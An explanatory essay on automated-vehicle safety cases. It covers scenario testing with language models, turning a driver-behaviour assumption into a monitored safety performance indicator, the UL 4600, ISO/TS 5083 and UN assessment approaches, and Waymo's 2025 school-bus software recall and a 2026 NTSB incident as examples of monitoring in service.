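
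The comparison with random scenarios is weaker than it appears. The language models usually chose the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, while the random generators chose any number of tiles from one to 20. A robot that has to visit about twice as many tiles has more chances to fail. A random generator that always used 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have shown how much the models' choice of layout contributed. The robot earns a point for each correct tile, so the extra tiles may also explain why it generally scored higher in the harder scenarios, a result that puzzled Hodge and colleagues.

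The models also produced less varied scenarios, placing obstacles mostly along eight compass directions. Hodge and colleagues therefore recommend combining random scenarios for coverage with the models' scenarios for difficult cases.

Their obstacles never moved, and there were no people. A simulator could include following drivers, but they would react as programmed, so it could not refute A1. A language model could still suggest situations the team had not considered, such as a van that swerves at the last moment and reveals the stopped car to the driver behind. The team would then have to observe real drivers.

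### Turning an assumption into an indicator

Some doubts about A1 will remain when the cars enter service. Developers can monitor them with safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds, each tied to a claim in the safety case. These indicators are central to UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products from the American standards organisation UL. According to *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021), the indicators include leading measures, such as how often one sensor channel fails to detect pedestrians, and lagging ones, such as the number of collisions, but not measures of passenger comfort.

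Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, had already proposed deriving leading indicators from the assumptions engineers made when designing a particular system. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Leveson (2015) observes that industries have spent decades looking for indicators that work everywhere, such as maintenance backlog, with little progress. According to a Flight Safety Foundation presentation (2018) that summarises the reasoning, accidents occur when assumptions are wrong, either from the start or because something has changed since.

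Leveson gives the example of Boeing's risk estimate for the lithium-ion batteries of the 787 airliner, which assumed one event in 10 million flight hours. Two events occurred in the first 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the assumed rate. Because the assumption was a number, two events were enough to discredit it.

A1 contains no number, so no amount of data could contradict it clearly. The team could restate it like this: no more than one approaching driver in 1,000 leaves it so late that only braking harder than 5 metres per second squared would stop their car in time. The stopped car's rear sensors can check this by measuring each approaching vehicle's speed v and distance d:

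Braking needed = v² / (2 × d)

At 50 km/h, the result reaches 5 metres per second squared when the other driver is 19 metres away. Drivers who change lanes at the last moment would also count, which is reasonable because the next driver may not have a free lane.

Suppose that 1,000 drivers a day approach stopped cars from the fleet. If the assumption is only just true, the team should expect seven late approaches a week. It might set the threshold at 14, which the count would reach by chance in about one week in 80 if the approaches are independent. If the true share of late approaches doubled, the count would reach the threshold in just over half of all weeks, and if it tripled, in 96% of them.

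As with the truck beacons, collisions would be too rare to reveal the change quickly. If one late approach in 1,000 ends in a collision, the fleet has a collision about every 1,000 days. Late approaches give a faster signal, but using them assumes that late approaches and collisions rise together, and the team should add that assumption to the diagram.

When the count reaches the threshold, the team crosses out A1, and G1 loses its support. The cars may still be safer than human drivers, but the argument no longer shows that people will avoid them when they stop. The developer should first reduce the exposure, for example by keeping the cars off the streets where most of the late approaches occurred, and then look for the cause, which might be an update that made the cars stop just beyond the crest of a hill.

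Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, feed such measurements back into the risk assessment, using the example of an aircraft that taxis autonomously. For a car, this could mean a worse controllability class and a higher ASIL for parts that a software update cannot replace. It is much easier to agree on the response before that happens.

A company can also stop an alarm by raising its threshold. At the chemical plant in Bhopal, India, somebody switched off the refrigeration that kept a toxic chemical cool and raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, so the alarm could not give early warning of the 1984 release. Leveson also describes a tendency to discount an indicator when it conflicts with other pressing goals. A company whose cars keep exceeding the limit of 14 late approaches could decide that 25 is normal. Somebody outside the team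 that runs the service should have to approve such a change.

### What the standards ask

ISO 26262 already requires developers to identify and validate assumptions about people's actions that affect an ASIL. Three newer documents cover the whole automated vehicle and what happens after launch.

UL 4600 lists topics that every safety case must address, but sets no pass or fail criteria for safety, according to UL's *Intent and key principles*. *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* adds that the standard gives assessors criteria for judging a safety case without prescribing what the case should look like. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), which ANSI's catalogue now marks as historical, contains extensive lists of prompts for road vehicles. UL 4600 treats feedback from service as essential. One purpose of its indicators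 is to check whether the assumptions in the safety case are true, though the developer chooses the threshold for each indicator.

ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, is a technical specification for Level 3 and Level 4 systems. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the developer's work after launch includes monitoring, handling incidents, managing changes and maintaining the vehicles. Managing a change, in their account, includes assessing its impact on safety and updating the safety case. When the prediction software changes, engineers would therefore revisit every assumption about how the car predicts others' movements, provided that the argument shows where those assumptions are.

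The UN's approach gives an authority a larger role. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes the assessment method that a UN working party was then developing. The method combines simulation, track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer's procedures, and monitoring in service. The manufacturer submits a safety case, and the authority decides whether the system meets the legal requirements.

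Some requirements are general, such as the rule in UN Regulation No. 157 against causing foreseeable and preventable collisions. Op den Camp and de Gelder expect developers to support compliance with these through an argument backed by quantified evidence, including evidence for which collisions count as foreseeable. Someone outside the company would then see many of the assumptions. But the working party supplied no tools for applying its method, and neither it nor the two standards specifies how many following drivers must react in time.

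### Waymo and the school buses

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 driverless cars because some had stopped for a school bus and then driven on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. The company's explanation of the cause appears in the defect description of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), although the form's field for the cause is empty.

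Waymo had designed its cars to avoid impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August, which Waymo deployed widely in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path. The feature had been in the software for some time before the release without causing this behaviour.

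The filing does not describe what Waymo's engineers believed, but the design implies an assumption that getting out of a bus's way would never conflict with waiting for it. That assumption may have been true, or nearly true, with the old prediction method, and it became false when the method changed. A review of the new method alone could easily have missed the problem, because the feature it disrupted was in another part of the software.

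Waymo found the defect through monitoring. It identified the first known case, which occurred on 22 September, from field data, and in October its engineers investigated an increased rate of such events. Waymo began installing a correction on 5 November, 44 days after the first case, and finished on 17 November. The new software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over clearing the way. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

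A good indicator for this behaviour would be the number of times a car moves off while the stop arm is out. Because the manoeuvre is illegal and endangers children, the threshold could be one occurrence. The event of 22 September would then have triggered an investigation immediately. Waymo says it determined only later that this event was the first of the series.

At least one wrong assumption about school buses remained after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent remote staff a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. A remote worker in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was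 hurt.

In the Austin incident, the car had stopped correctly, but a remote worker's wrong answer led it to drive on. The problem in the San Francisco power cut was whether remote staff would answer in time. How often they answer correctly needs a separate indicator, which Waymo could measure by having a second person check a sample of answers against the video.

### Learning at the public's risk

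The parents and children at those bus stops had not agreed to help Waymo test its software. The most serious objection to relying on monitoring is that it can reveal a false assumption only after cars designed around that assumption are driving in traffic.

Waymo's chief safety officer answered criticism partly by citing the company's overall record. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) quotes a figure of 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have. If that is right, it is a strong reason to let the cars operate, but it is weak evidence about a defect that appears only around school buses. Axios also reports a demand that Waymo stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars obeyed the law. That seems proportionate, since it would have removed much of the danger by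 suspending service for a few hours a day in a small part of the city.

Developers can find some of these problems without putting anyone at risk. Before releasing new prediction software, a company can run it on recordings of past encounters with school buses and count how often the car would have moved off too early. Such replays are often unreliable because the other road users in a recording cannot respond to what the new software does, but that matters less here because the correct behaviour is to stay still.

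A company can also release software to a few cars first. In an invented example, each car meets one school bus per school day, and a defect makes it drive on too early in one encounter out of 200. A trial with 100 cars would produce two or three violations on average in the first week, with a 92% chance of at least one. A fleet of 3,067 cars would produce about 77. But if the defect appeared only once in 5,000 encounters, the trial would have a 10% chance of revealing it in a week, and the company would probably release the software to the whole fleet without knowing about the defect.
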